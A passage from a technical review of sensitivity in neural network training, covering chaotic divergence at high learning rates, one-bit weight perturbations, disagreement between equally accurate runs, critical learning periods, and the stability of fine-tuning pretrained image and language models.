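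In those runs the highest curvature later settled close to 2/η, the threshold in the linear account. Batch gradient descent often behaves this way, which researchers call training at the edge of stability. Curvature can exceed the threshold without derailing training, because the loss surface is not exactly quadratic. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, found several curvatures 5–14% above 2/η in a small transformer that kept training without trouble, while the curvature along the step it took was equal to 2/η. By the linear formula, a gap between copies along those steeper directions would grow by 10–28% per update, so small differences can grow even while the loss is stable.

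A toy model in the 2025 paper shows how a high learning rate alone can produce chaos. It has a single weight with the loss ¼w⁴ − ½w², which has minima at 1 and −1. Its update rule is the same as that of the two-weight network when both weights are equal. The curvature at each minimum is 2, which exceeds the 2/η threshold when the learning rate η is above 1, so the weight no longer settles there. At higher learning rates, the weight jumps between two values, then four, then eight, and eventually moves without a repeating pattern. None of this happens at η = 0.1. The two-weight network is sensitive at the start only because it starts near a ridge, so sensitivity to a tiny change doesn't imply chaos.

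In *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics*, Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa (2026) examine whether runs that separate exponentially also end in different places. For each learning rate, they trained one reference network and 25 slightly perturbed copies, then used multidimensional scaling to place the final weights along a single axis. The endpoints stayed close together at learning rates below about 7.5 and spread widely above that. They interpret the endpoints as separate minima, but they did not measure loss barriers, and endpoints spread along one flat valley would look much the same on this axis.

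These experiments use mostly tiny networks, no mini-batches and a constant, very high learning rate. The largest network has 789,258 weights, about as many as Kwok and colleagues' ResNet-20, but it is a plain fully connected network trained to only 30% accuracy on CIFAR-10, far below the ResNet-20s. A learning rate of 10 is a hundred times the ResNet-20's peak rate, although the numbers aren't directly comparable because the two networks have different curvatures. The studies show that training can amplify a tiny difference exponentially for a few dozen updates, but it is still unclear whether this happens at ordinary learning rates in a modern architecture.

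### The tangent kernel slows down

Another way to explain the sensitive period is to look for something in the network that changes quickly at first and then settles. One candidate is the empirical neural tangent kernel, a table with an entry for every pair of training images:

k(x, x′) = J(x) · J(x′)

where J(x) lists the derivatives of the output for image x with respect to every weight. If an update on one picture of a frog raises the network's frog score for that picture, the kernel gives the accompanying change for another picture. If the kernel stayed fixed, the network would train like a model that is linear in its weights. In a real network the kernel changes as the weights move, so the network is also learning which images should affect each other.

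Fort and colleagues measured the cosine dissimilarity between kernels 0.4 epochs apart. In their ResNet-20s, the kernel changed very fast at first. The rate of change fell as the error barrier between copies shrank, then levelled off at a low value once the barrier had gone. The same happened with a constant learning rate.

One experiment tested how much the kernel had learned early in training. A network was trained normally up to some epoch, then replaced with its linear approximation around the current weights, which was trained to the end. After only three or four epochs of normal training, the linear model had at most a third of the error of a network linearised at the start. It took 30 to 90 epochs of normal training, or 15–45% of the full run, before the linear model matched a network trained normally throughout.

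With a very low learning rate, ordinary training beat the linear approximation only during the first few epochs, and its advantage shrank in step with the error barrier. This fits the split of the Hessian into two parts, because a model that is linear in its weights has only the part whose curvature can't be negative. Training should therefore do little to push apart nearby copies of a network that behaves almost linearly.

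The fit is imperfect at normal learning rates, because networks become stable well before they become linear. Zhou and colleagues found that the kernel kept changing after the sensitive period but stayed within a narrow range of directions, which they call the cone effect. They measured the distance from the kernels at updates 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 to later kernels, and found that it rose for a while and then stayed nearly constant. When they switched from normal to linear training partway through a run of 10,000 updates, later switches generally gave better test accuracy, including switches after update 2,000. Nonlinear training was therefore still improving test accuracy long after the copies had stopped separating.

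The kernel and the barrier settle at about the same time, but neither experiment shows that one causes the other. Something else, such as the rapid drop in loss early in training, could cause both.

### The leading directions of the weights settle

Yunis proposes a different candidate, in the weight matrices themselves. Any matrix W can be written as a sum of simple pieces:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

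Each piece responds to one input pattern v with one output pattern u, at a strength set by the singular value σ. The patterns u and v are called singular vectors. In image classifiers, image generators, speech recognisers and language models, Yunis found that larger singular values grew faster than smaller ones, and that the leading singular vectors stopped changing well before training ended. Networks that could be averaged without a rise in loss tended to share their leading singular vectors.

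Yunis hypothesises that copies made after the leading singular vectors have settled will keep those vectors, and so stay similar enough to be averaged. Copies made earlier can develop different leading vectors. The idea comes from theory about deep linear networks, in which larger singular values provably grow faster under certain conditions. These conditions often include alignment between the singular vectors of neighbouring layers, but Yunis found only weak alignment in practical networks. So the theory motivates the hypothesis but does not prove it, and the link to averaging is so far only a strong correlation.

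The leading singular vectors of a weight matrix should become harder to disturb during training. A random matrix has singular values crowded close together, and training pulls the largest ones away from the rest. By a standard result, a small change to a matrix turns its leading singular vectors by an angle of at most roughly the size of the change divided by the difference between σ₁ and σ₂. A change of size 0.001 can turn them by about 6 degrees when the difference is 0.01, but by at most 0.06 degrees when it is 1. The two-weight network shows a crude version of this. Whether a run goes to (1, 1) or (−1, −1) is a matter of sign, and reversing the sign takes a larger push as the weights grow.

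### Warm-up, width and other training settings

If sensitivity depends on the learning rate and the curvature, changing how a network trains should change it. Kwok and colleagues varied the settings of their standard ResNet-20 run on CIFAR-10 one at a time. The paper's main text and its appendix agree on some of the results and contradict each other on two:

| Change to the standard run | Main text | Appendix |
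|---|---|---|
| Warm-up over 20% of training instead of 2% | More stable | – |
| Wider, shallower network (ResNet-8) of similar size | Most stable | – |
| AdamW instead of SGD | Less stable | Less stable |
| Batches of 512 images instead of 128 | More stable | Higher barriers |
| Weight decay | Less stable | Slightly more stable, mainly just after initialisation |

Combining the longer warm-up with the wider network made training more stable than either change alone, but perturbations at initialisation still led to barriers.

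The linear account suggests why a longer warm-up helps only partly. A low learning rate η raises the threshold 2/η, which removes the growth caused by high curvature. It does less to limit growth from negative curvature, which depends on the sum of the learning rates so far. The distance that training has covered also depends roughly on this sum, so a slower start spreads the same growth over more updates. In the two-weight network, the perturbed run would still reach (−1, −1) at a learning rate of 0.001, but later than at 0.1. The barriers that remain after a long warm-up may come from ridges with negative curvature, although Kwok and colleagues did not measure curvature in these runs.

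They suggest that the wider network's training is closer to the theoretical limit of infinite width, in which the tangent kernel doesn't change. This experiment is some of the best support for the kernel explanation because it involves changing the network, not just observing a correlation. But the ResNet-8 also has fewer layers, so the experiment can't separate the effect of width from that of depth.

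AdamW rescales each weight's step, so the multiplier depends on the rescaled curvature and not on the Hessian alone. Copies trained with AdamW ended further apart in weight space than those trained with SGD. The researchers suspect that SGD's noise steers it away from sharply curved regions. The two runs used different learning rates, 0.003 for AdamW and 0.1 for SGD, with no obvious way to make them equivalent.

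The batch-size result is hard to interpret even without the contradiction. The large-batch run lasted 10,000 updates and the standard run 25,000, so the large-batch run's 2% warm-up took 200 updates instead of 500, which alone could make that run less stable. The main text's version agrees with earlier work, which Kwok and colleagues cite, showing that larger batches make a network more stable to training noise. But larger batches also reduced the noise in those experiments, so the networks may have been no less sensitive to a perturbation of a given size. The appendix instead links its result to evidence that large batches lead training to sharper minima.

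Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each update, which adds a small positive amount to the curvature in every direction. This alone should pull copies together. But with a learning rate of 0.1 and a common decay setting of 0.0001, it shrinks the gap between them by only 0.001% per update, or about 0.01% with momentum, which is far too little to cancel growth of several percent. If weight decay changes early stability, in either direction, it probably does so by leading training to a part of the loss surface with different curvature.

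## How the final models differ

A perturbed network can end in a different basin and still perform as well as the original. In Kwok and colleagues' ResNet-20 runs, for example, barrier height had no visible relation to final accuracy. Whether an early perturbation makes a network worse or only different depends on the size of the perturbation, how many spare weights the network has, and whether the perturbation happens once or continues for many epochs.

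### Changing one bit of one weight

Cecilia Summers and Michael Dinneen tested the smallest possible perturbation in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*. They trained a ResNet-14 on CIFAR-10 for 500 epochs with all training noise fixed and got a test accuracy of 90.0%. Then they repeated the run after moving one randomly chosen weight in the first layer to the next number that a 32-bit format can hold, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313.

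The two networks differed in accuracy by 0.18 percentage points after one epoch, 2.33 after two and 10.42 after three, when one network had 41.27% and the other 30.85%. Three epochs are fewer than 300 updates at 512 images per batch. By the end of training the gap had almost closed, and the perturbed network had 90.12% accuracy.

Summers and Dinneen then ran the experiment 100 times, changing a different random weight each time. On average, two of the resulting networks gave different labels to 10.6% of the test images. They also trained 100 networks in which everything random varied: the initial weights, the order of the images, the augmentation and the rounding of the graphics library. Those networks disagreed on 10.7%. Varying any one of these sources alone gave 10.5–10.7%. The one-bit result suggests that the source hardly matters because any noise that changes the weights, even in the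 last digit, is enough to cause the full divergence. In 2021 most practitioners attributed most of the variation between runs to the random initial weights.

The table gives the average disagreement between two networks for some of the other models they tried.

| Model and data | One-bit change | Everything random |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model, CIFAR-10 | 0.0% | 5.5% |
| One hidden layer, fully connected, CIFAR-10 | 23.4% | 24.9% |
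| One hidden layer, convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 6.4% | 12.7% |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 6.5% | 6.6% |
| Small convolutional network, MNIST | 0.30% | 0.56% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 20.6% | 20.7% |
| Recurrent language model, Penn Treebank | 17.7% | 17.4% |

The perturbed linear models, whose loss has no negative curvature, stayed close to the original throughout training. Linear models still disagreed on 5.5% of images when all sources of randomness varied, because new noise keeps changing the weights even if training doesn't amplify those changes. In networks with a single hidden layer, changing one bit was enough to make the final models disagree. In the convolutional network, this caused about half as much disagreement as varying all the randomness, and in the fully connected network it caused nearly as much.

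Summers and Dinneen tried to make training less sensitive, but the spread between runs stayed about the same when they trained for between 50 and 2,000 epochs, changed the learning rate or momentum, switched to Adam, or limited the size of the gradients. Runs of wider networks disagreed less, on 3.8% of images at eight times the standard width, but these networks were also more accurate. Changing one bit in the weights still produced as much disagreement between them as varying every source of randomness.

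### Why equally good networks disagree

Keller Jordan's *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* finds that nearly all of the small accuracy differences between training runs are specific to the test images. Jordan trained 60,000 ResNet-9s on CIFAR-10 for 64 epochs each, and the best run scored 1.4 points higher than the worst. He then split the test images into halves. The quarter of the runs that did best on the first half did only 0.02 points better than average on the second. He estimates that accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images would vary between runs with a standard deviation of only 0.033 points, compared with 0.15 on the actual test set.

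The networks' errors on different images behave as if they were independent, with a different error rate for each image. A network that misses one hard image is no more likely than the others to miss another. In one pair of test images, 36.2% of the networks labelled the first correctly and 60.7% the second. If the two events were independent, 21.97% of the networks would be expected to label both correctly, and 21.83% did.

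In Summers and Dinneen's runs, the ResNet-14s had a disagreement of 10.6%, close to their error of 10.0%. Earlier work that Jordan builds on may explain why. It found that among images that 35% of trained networks label "cat", for example, about 35% are cats. The true label then behaves like the answer of one more network, so two networks should disagree with each other about as often as either is wrong. The match is looser on ImageNet, where the error was 28.1% and the disagreement 20.6%.

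Jordan found two exceptions: a pretrained language model whose further training was unstable, and test data that differ from the training data. On ImageNet-Sketch, which has drawings in place of photographs, the estimated standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.257 points, compared with 0.034 on the ordinary test images. Two runs that look equally good on familiar data can differ noticeably on unfamiliar data. Short runs also differ in quality, with an estimated standard deviation of 0.52 points when the complete training run lasted only four epochs. Jordan also replicated the one-bit result, but found that it depends on how long training lasts.

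Language models also end up with similar averages but different answers. Liu and colleagues changed the weights of their small model by one part in 100,000 at a sensitive checkpoint. After 200 more updates, the validation loss of the two copies barely differed, but they chose a different most probable token at 35.7% of positions and gave different answers to 16.2% of benchmark questions. Only 0.8% of their generated passages were identical. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense with two options per question, 28 of 200 answers changed while accuracy stayed at 56.0%, so 14 answers became wrong and 14 became right. That accuracy is barely better than guessing, however, and a model that is nearly guessing will change its answers easily. The larger model, OLMo-1B, was less sensitive. After 1,000 updates, its copies disagreed on 2.3% of tokens, and 63.6% of their passages were identical.

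Liu and colleagues also suppressed the effect by damping AdamW's updates during the most sensitive stretches of training. Disagreement on the most probable token fell to 0.83%, but validation loss rose by 0.11, almost twice the largest loss gap their weight perturbations had caused.

### Runs that stay identical for the first 50 epochs

A 2021 result seems to conflict with the finding that a network's basin settles early. Summers and Dinneen trained 100 copies of a network identically up to some epoch, then let the training noise differ between them until the end. When the noise began to differ after 50 of the 500 epochs, final accuracy varied almost as much as when it differed from the start, and the spread shrank only gradually as the onset moved later. If only the start of training were sensitive, a late onset should have left the copies nearly alike. Fifty epochs are about 4,900 updates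 in this setup, well past the 2,000 at which Frankle and colleagues found a ResNet-20 stable.

The two experiments conflict mostly because they measure different things. A basin is defined by the average loss along a line, and a network can move a long way within one basin while its answers on borderline photographs keep changing. Kwok and colleagues note that even their pairs with no barrier had somewhat different internal representations. Networks can therefore be stable in Frankle and colleagues' sense and still disagree a good deal.

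The spread in accuracy is also a blunt measure of disagreement, as a short calculation shows. Let εᵢ be the share of runs that get image i wrong. If errors are independent, the variance of accuracy over n test images is

(1/n²) Σᵢ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)

If a run gets image i wrong with probability εᵢ, the probability that exactly one of two runs gets it right is 2εᵢ(1 − εᵢ). If d is the share of images that exactly one of two runs gets right, the standard deviation of accuracy over n test images is √(d/2n). In the one-bit experiment, d is at most the 10.6% disagreement rate, because two networks can also disagree when both are wrong. With 10,000 test images, this gives a standard deviation of at most 0.23 points, and the measured value was 0.21. Because of the square root, a 25% drop in d reduces the standard deviation by only 13%. With 100 runs, the estimate of the standard deviation is uncertain by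 5–10%, so disagreement could drop substantially at epoch 50 while the measured standard deviation barely changed.

In the delayed-onset test, each copy also received its own fresh noise for the remaining 450 epochs, which can spread networks out even within a single basin, as it did with the linear models. A single perturbation at epoch 50, followed by identical noise, would have tested whether training still amplified small differences at that point. It probably did to some extent, because one source of noise is the graphics library's rounding, which is so tiny that it could hardly have a large effect without amplification. Slightly negative curvature late in training would allow this amplification without necessarily carrying the runs into different basins.

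### Do the branches differ only in neuron order?

Kwok and colleagues aligned the neurons of each perturbed ResNet-20 with those of its unperturbed counterpart, and the barriers between the two stayed as high as before, whether the perturbation came early or late. This suggests that the perturbations did more than reorder neurons, since reordering alone would not change a model's behaviour.

The matching algorithm's failure to remove the barrier is weak evidence by itself, because the algorithm often fails on networks of ordinary width. According to Kiss and colleagues, it first removed barriers only in networks with layer normalisation that were 16 to 32 times wider than the standard design. The ResNet-20s in the perturbation experiments have layer normalisation but, judging by their number of weights, are only about twice the standard width. Stronger evidence is that the algorithm did not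 lower the barrier between these branches at all, whereas it usually lowers the barrier at least partly between networks trained from unrelated random starts.

The branches' shared starting weights complicate this argument, because whatever remains of them at the end of training favours the existing order of neurons. An algorithm that matches neurons by the overlap of their weights may therefore keep them in place even where a different order would give a lower barrier. Reordering is also only one kind of symmetry. The two solutions of the two-weight network compute the same function but have a barrier between them, and reordering cannot remove it because the network has only one hidden neuron.

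Comparing the networks' predictions avoids these difficulties. A network and its reordered copy give the same label to every image, so reordering can't explain any of the 10.6% disagreement after a one-bit change, and the networks must compute different functions. Two networks can differ in both function and neuron order, so it is still unclear how much of the barrier a better reordering would remove.

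### Ensembles of networks trained from scratch

Disagreement between networks is useful in an ensemble, which averages the predictions of several networks. Suppose two networks classify a photograph of a cat. One gives "cat" a probability of 0.9, and the other gives "cat" 0.4 and "dog" 0.6. The average favours "cat", so the ensemble is right even though the second network is wrong. Averaging doesn't help when both networks make identical mistakes.

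In Summers and Dinneen's experiments, averaging two ResNet-14s that differed by a single bit at the start of training raised accuracy by 1.82 points over a single network. Averaging two networks trained with all sources of randomness varied gave the same gain. The one-bit change still requires a second full training run.

Kwok and colleagues compared pairs of original and perturbed networks across a range of perturbation times and sizes. Earlier and larger perturbations produced less similar internal representations, measured by angular CKA, and dissimilar pairs tended to have higher barriers. The less similar the representations of the original and perturbed ResNet-20s, the better their ensemble did on test images. Branching late to make an ensemble saves most of the computation of the second run, but the two networks will then be too similar to gain much from averaging. The relation between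 dissimilarity and ensemble performance did not hold for some pretrained image models, so dissimilar representations do not guarantee a better ensemble.

Summers and Dinneen got five networks from one training run by raising and lowering the learning rate in five cycles and saving the network each time the rate reached zero. Averaging the five networks' predictions cut the variation between runs by 48% on average across their measures. When they also averaged over flipped and shifted versions of each test image, the reduction rose to 61%. Averaging cancelled much of the disagreement between runs, but it didn't make the training itself more stable.

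### Weight changes that lower accuracy

Much larger perturbations can make a network worse. In *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training*, Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020) pruned ResNet-20s on CIFAR-10, reset the remaining weights to their values from early in training, and trained again. When the weights were reset to their values at update 500, the sparse network matched the full network's accuracy with 16.8% of the weights. Resetting to the original random values gave lower accuracy, so something in the first 500 updates helped, and the researchers tested what would remove that benefit.

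At k = 500, Gaussian noise of 0.5 to 1 times the spread of the initial weights did little harm, but more noise lowered accuracy to that of a sparse network reset to its random start. At k = 2,000, the networks tolerated noise of the full initial spread and kept part of the benefit of early training even at twice that. Shuffling the weights within each layer removed this benefit at both times. Across all the perturbations, larger changes generally meant lower accuracy, with correlations around −0.7, but some changes of nearly equal size had very different effects. Frankle, Schwab and Morcos chose pruned networks because damage is easier to see in them, so a full ResNet-20 would probably lose less accuracy.

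Spare weights seem to protect a network from small changes. *It's Hard for Neural Networks To Learn the Game of Life* (2020) examines networks with only as many weights as the task needs. The networks had to predict the next state of a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules, depending on their neighbours. Flipping the sign of one random weight, in a set of initial weights that had led to a perfect solution, made training fail about 20% of the time. Four to six flips made it fail more than half the time. An overparametrised network pushed off one path usually finds another good solution, but a minimal network has few others to find.

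### Early data that do lasting harm

Poor data early in training can do lasting damage that a one-time change to the weights usually doesn't. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, took the idea of a critical period from animal development, in which poor vision early in life can impair sight permanently. They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 images blurred by shrinking them to 8 by 8 pixels and enlarging them again, then switched to sharp images for another 160 epochs. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network never matched one trained only on sharp images, and its final error was up to three times as high.

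Achille and colleagues blurred the training images for a window of 40 epochs and moved the window through training. The damage was greatest when the window began around epoch 30, whereas sensitivity to a tiny weight perturbation falls within the first epoch or so. A falling learning rate can't fully explain the lasting harm, since a network trained at a constant rate also had a critical period, although a longer one.

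The kind of disruption also mattered. Networks that trained first on upside-down images or scrambled labels recovered completely. Replacing the images with pure noise did some harm, but less than blurring them. A network can't learn anything about pictures from noise, but it learns from blurred pictures to rely on coarse shapes and do without fine detail. Achille and colleagues also measured the Fisher information F, which predicts that a small weight change δ will immediately change the network's output by roughly δ·Fδ. Its total over all weights rose quickly early in training and then fell, and the damage from blur followed the same curve. Without blur, the strongest connections were in the middle layers. Long blurring moved them to the top layers, where they stayed if the sharp images came too late.

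*Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) trained a network with separate pathways for the left and right halves of each image. Blurring only the right half early in training permanently reduced the network's use of that half.

Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, examined whether early exposure to one kind of data makes later data harder to learn. They first trained small image classifiers with two hidden layers, some on random labels before the real task and others on the real task from the start. Narrow networks that began with random labels ended with lower accuracy, even after a second phase four times as long as the first. The gap nearly vanished in wide networks. The narrow networks also reused more of the neurons that had been most active in the first phase.

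Harwani and Zheng trained language models of 100 million to 1 billion weights on either English or another corpus, such as code, mathematics, German or Finnish, for the first half of training. The second half was the same for all models, with three in four updates on English. Models that began with another corpus had a higher final loss on English at every size. Some of this gap would probably appear in any order, because the English-first models had 87.5% of their updates on English and the others had 37.5%. A cleaner test would give both groups the same total of each corpus and vary only the order. Mixing English batches into 30% of updates from the beginning narrowed the gap and lowered the average loss over both corpora. This fits an effect of early data, but it also increased the amount of English.

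### When training erases the effect of initialisation

The initial weights are the earliest state a researcher can change. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) multiplied the random initial weights of a ResNet-9 by factors from 0.1 to 2.5 and compared the final test accuracies on CIFAR-10. Under SGD with a low learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 128, test accuracy ranged from 85.0% for the smallest initial weights to 58.6% for the largest, although every network fitted at least 99.5% of its training images. Extending training to 5,000 epochs left this range essentially unchanged. With the optimisers Adam, AdamW or Muon, the range was only 4 to 5 percentage points.

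The effect disappeared with ordinary SGD settings (a learning rate of 0.1, momentum, weight decay and augmentation), where accuracy reached 94.2% and differed by 0.0 points across initial scales. The low-learning-rate runs are diagnostic, and few people would use those settings in practice.

The two-weight network shows why the learning rate matters so much. Each update multiplies w₁ + w₂ by 1 + ηr and w₁ − w₂ by 1 − ηr, where r = 1 − w₁w₂. Their product, w₁² − w₂², is a measure of how unbalanced the starting weights were, and each update multiplies it by

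1 − η²r²

With r near 1, an update at a learning rate η of 0.1 removes about 1% of the imbalance, and an update at 0.001 removes about 0.0001%. The slower run needs about 100 times as many updates to fit the data, so it still removes only about a hundredth as much in total. Weight decay of strength λ removes a fraction of about 2ηλ per update, which is proportional to η, not η².

Das and colleagues propose that the initial scale of a full network should stop mattering once either of two sums over all updates is large enough. The sums are of η²/b for SGD noise and ηλ for weight decay, where η is the learning rate, b is the batch size and λ is the weight-decay coefficient. In their runs, the range was 17.4 points at a weight-decay total of 0.94 and less than 1 point at a total of 4.7. They derive these rules from linear networks and present them as an unproven guide for real ones.

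These experiments vary the scale of the initial weights and average over ten random draws, so they test whether accuracy depends on scale, not whether two draws lead to the same solution. The settings that erased the effect of scale resemble those of the one-bit experiment, which used the same momentum and weight decay. In that experiment, two runs still gave different labels to 10.6% of the images. Training can therefore make a network's accuracy independent of the scale of its initial weights, while its labels for thousands of images still depend on the last bit of a single initial weight.

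## Perturbing models that are already pretrained

People rarely train a network from random weights for a practical task. Instead, they fine-tune a pretrained model, which means they take a model already trained on a large general dataset and continue training it on a smaller, more specific one. In a branching experiment this changes only the starting state, but that matters a great deal. Changing one weight can send a ResNet-20 to a different basin during the first few epochs of training, and a pretrained model is long past that stage. A fine-tuning run may therefore begin in a region where small changes no longer affect where it ends.

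There are two reasons to doubt this. A basin belongs to one loss surface, and new data change that surface, so the pretrained weights may now be high on a slope. The new task also usually has its own labels, so researchers replace the output layer, or head, with one that has random weights and therefore starts untrained.

### Image models in one basin, language models in several

Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 to diagnose chest X-rays and to recognise objects in photographs, clip art and quick sketches. Two fine-tuning runs on the same task ended with no barrier between them. Two runs from random weights had clear barriers between them, even when they started from the same weights.

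The fine-tuned networks also ended much closer together. On clip art, two of them were 178 apart in weight space, compared with 822 for two networks trained from scratch. A fine-tuned network was 157 from the pretrained weights. If both runs had moved that far in unrelated directions, they would have ended 157 × √2 ≈ 222 apart. A gap of 178 implies a cosine of about 0.36 between the two directions, so the runs moved partly in the same direction.

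Neyshabur and colleagues also fine-tuned from checkpoints saved during pretraining. On photographs and clip art, later checkpoints gave better final accuracy up to about epoch 60, while on sketches the benefit levelled off by epoch 10. They infer that the model enters its final basin at some point during pretraining and that checkpoints from before then lie outside it.

Language models did not fit this picture. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) examined 100 copies of BERT, a 2018 language model, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the seed, which set the head's random weights and the order of the data. They fell into two clusters, with low barriers within each cluster and high barriers between them.

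The two clusters had almost the same accuracy on ordinary validation data, 84.4% for the larger and 83.9% for the smaller, 12-model cluster. On sentence pairs that use the same words to mean different things, the larger cluster averaged 30.1% and the smaller 9.6%. For example, "The clerk thanked the judge" does not follow from "The judge thanked the clerk", but a model that only checks for shared words will conclude that it does. Models in the smaller cluster mostly behaved as if they only checked for shared words.

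A task on duplicate questions also produced two clusters. On a third task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, one model out of 48 stood apart. Those 48 runs differed only in data order, so a split doesn't require different random heads, though they do seem to contribute. When Juneja and colleagues trained the head first, with the other weights frozen, and then fine-tuned the whole network, the barriers shrank and the clusters mostly disappeared. Training a single linear layer on fixed inputs is a convex problem, so every run approaches the same solution before the other layers start to change.

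### A ResNet-50 moved between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

Both studies trained their networks with fresh noise throughout, so their results can't show how large a perturbation a pretrained model can withstand. Kwok and colleagues measured this using single perturbations and otherwise identical training noise. They pretrained ResNet-50s on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 for 75,000 updates, then fine-tuned them on the other dataset for 20,000. The table gives their results for the final pretraining checkpoint, with batch noise added at the first fine-tuning update.

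| Noise, as a share of initialisation scale | CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10: distance | Barrier | CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100: distance | Barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 39.4 | 0.00 | 68.0 | 0.00 |
| 0.1% | 39.5 | 0.00 | 68.1 | 0.00 |
| 1% | 40.4 | 0.00 | 70.7 | 0.01 |

With the smallest noise, the two copies end at a distance of 39 from each other, and noise a thousand times larger increases that distance by only 1. Fine-tuning therefore still amplifies a tiny difference, but the final distance hardly depends on the size of the perturbation. The two endpoints stay in the same basin, unlike in training from scratch.

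The final gap probably depends on how far fine-tuning moves the weights. Perturbing later, at update 2,000, left slightly less room to diverge and gave gaps of 38 and 64–66.

Barriers were slightly higher from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, but never exceeded 0.01 for noise up to 1%. Most of the distances in this direction have a reported spread of exactly zero, which suggests that each comes from a single run. The small difference in barriers is therefore weak evidence on its own. Kwok and colleagues suggest that CIFAR-100, with its finer classes, is better preparation for CIFAR-10 than the reverse.

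The length of pretraining mattered more. Checkpoints from 30% and 100% of the way through pretraining gave near-zero barriers at these noise levels. A checkpoint from 0.24% of the way (180 updates) gave barriers similar to those from training from random weights. The late checkpoints' advantage over training from scratch was clearest with noise at 10% of the initialisation scale.

### Four vision transformers

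Kwok and colleagues also fine-tuned four vision transformers on CIFAR-100 for five epochs. The models have 86 million to 632 million weights, and their developers had pretrained them on ImageNet-21k, which has about 21,000 classes. In all four, earlier and larger perturbations led to higher barriers, as in the convolutional networks.

Two of the models have the same design and 86 million weights each, but one was trained further on the 1,000-class version of ImageNet, and its barriers were about ten times as high. Kwok and colleagues take this as a sign that longer pretraining can make fine-tuning less stable. However, the comparison involves only two models, and the extra training was on a narrower task, so the cause could be specialisation rather than the length of pretraining.

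### Language models at different stages of pretraining

MultiBERT is a collection of BERT models with checkpoints saved throughout pretraining. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints from updates 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million (the end of pretraining) on five text-classification tasks. Earlier perturbations during fine-tuning again led to higher barriers at every checkpoint, and the barriers depended more on the size of the noise than they did in the ResNet-50s.

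More pretraining did not reliably increase stability. On QNLI, which tests whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, and RTE, which tests whether one text follows from another, the fully pretrained checkpoint had the highest barriers of the three. The researchers also fine-tuned OLMo-1B, an open language model with about a billion weights, on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems for schoolchildren. They started from checkpoints that had processed 4 billion, 1.5 trillion and 3 trillion tokens, trained each for 5,000 updates, and found that later checkpoints led to higher barriers.

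Liu and colleagues appear to have run the largest perturb-and-continue experiment so far, on a newer OLMo with 1.485 billion weights. They continued its pretraining rather than fine-tuning it on a new task. The disagreement between its copies reached 2.3% within 200 updates and was still 2.3% after 1,000. The largest open models have hundreds of times as many weights, and nobody seems to have published a branching experiment at that scale.

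### Can too much pretraining make a model fragile?

Kwok and colleagues conjecture that the fully pretrained MultiBERT had overfitted its pretraining data and become brittle. MultiBERT went through its data about 100 times, so overfitting is possible. They point to the model's accuracy before fine-tuning, which was lower for the last checkpoint:

| Task | Pretraining updates | Accuracy before fine-tuning | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
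|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI | 20,000 | 54% | 84% |
| QNLI | 200,000 | 52% | 89% |
| QNLI | 2 million | 44% | 91% |
| RTE | 20,000 | 53% | 64% |
| RTE | 200,000 | 53% | 64% |
| RTE | 2 million | 47% | 66% |

The results before fine-tuning are weak evidence. Both tasks have two possible answers, so guessing gives about 50% accuracy, and the losses of 0.70 to 0.75 are no better than the 0.69 that comes from giving each answer equal probability. A head that has not yet learned the task would produce numbers like these whatever the state of the other layers. After fine-tuning, the fully pretrained checkpoint had the best test accuracy and the lowest test loss on all five tasks, even though it was less stable.

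*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) gives stronger evidence that long pretraining makes weights fragile. After instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, an OLMo-1B model pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse on some benchmarks than its checkpoint from 2.3 trillion tokens. Before tuning, the model had kept improving on the tests as pretraining continued, so this is not overfitting in the usual sense.

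The learning rate fell during the run that produced these OLMo checkpoints, so later checkpoints also had lower rates. To remove that difference, the team pretrained small models of 15 to 90 million weights on 4 to 128 billion tokens, each with its own learning-rate schedule ending at zero. They then added Gaussian noise scaled to the initial weights, as Kwok and colleagues do, and measured the damage to text prediction without further training. For a fixed noise size, the damage grew steadily with the amount of pretraining.

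Their theory explains this in a linear network with two layers, W₁W₂, that learns a d by d matrix. Training picks up the matrix's singular values σₙ one at a time, from the largest down. Learning the nth one lowers the loss by σₙ². But it also makes both layers larger, and noise of variance γ² in one layer gets multiplied by the weights of the other. The expected loss after noise therefore changes by about

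2dγ²σₙ − σₙ²

Suppose d = 100 and γ = 0.05, so that 2dγ² = 0.5. Learning a singular value of 2 adds 1 to the damage from noise but reduces the error by 4. Learning one of 0.2 adds 0.1 to the damage and reduces the error by only 0.04, so a network that stopped training before learning it would perform better after the noise. Past a certain point, each further detail is too small to justify the fragility it adds. Fine-tuning can have the same effect as the noise when the new task conflicts with the old one.

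This supports fragility but is not direct evidence of barriers. The noise test measures how fast the loss rises around one model, whereas a barrier depends on the surface between two models after training. The pattern also has exceptions. Springer and colleagues found no such decline in a 7-billion-weight OLMo up to 3 trillion tokens. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained for longer. Juneja and colleagues found no clear clusters among its fine-tuned copies, although the barriers were about as high as BERT's. In the ResNet-50s, longer pretraining helped. These models differ in architecture, data and task at once, so nobody yet knows which difference determines whether more pretraining stabilises fine-tuning.

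### Averaging fine-tuned models

If k models start from the same pretrained weights θ₀, merging them by averaging gives

θ̄ = θ₀ + (1/k) Σᵢ (θᵢ − θ₀)

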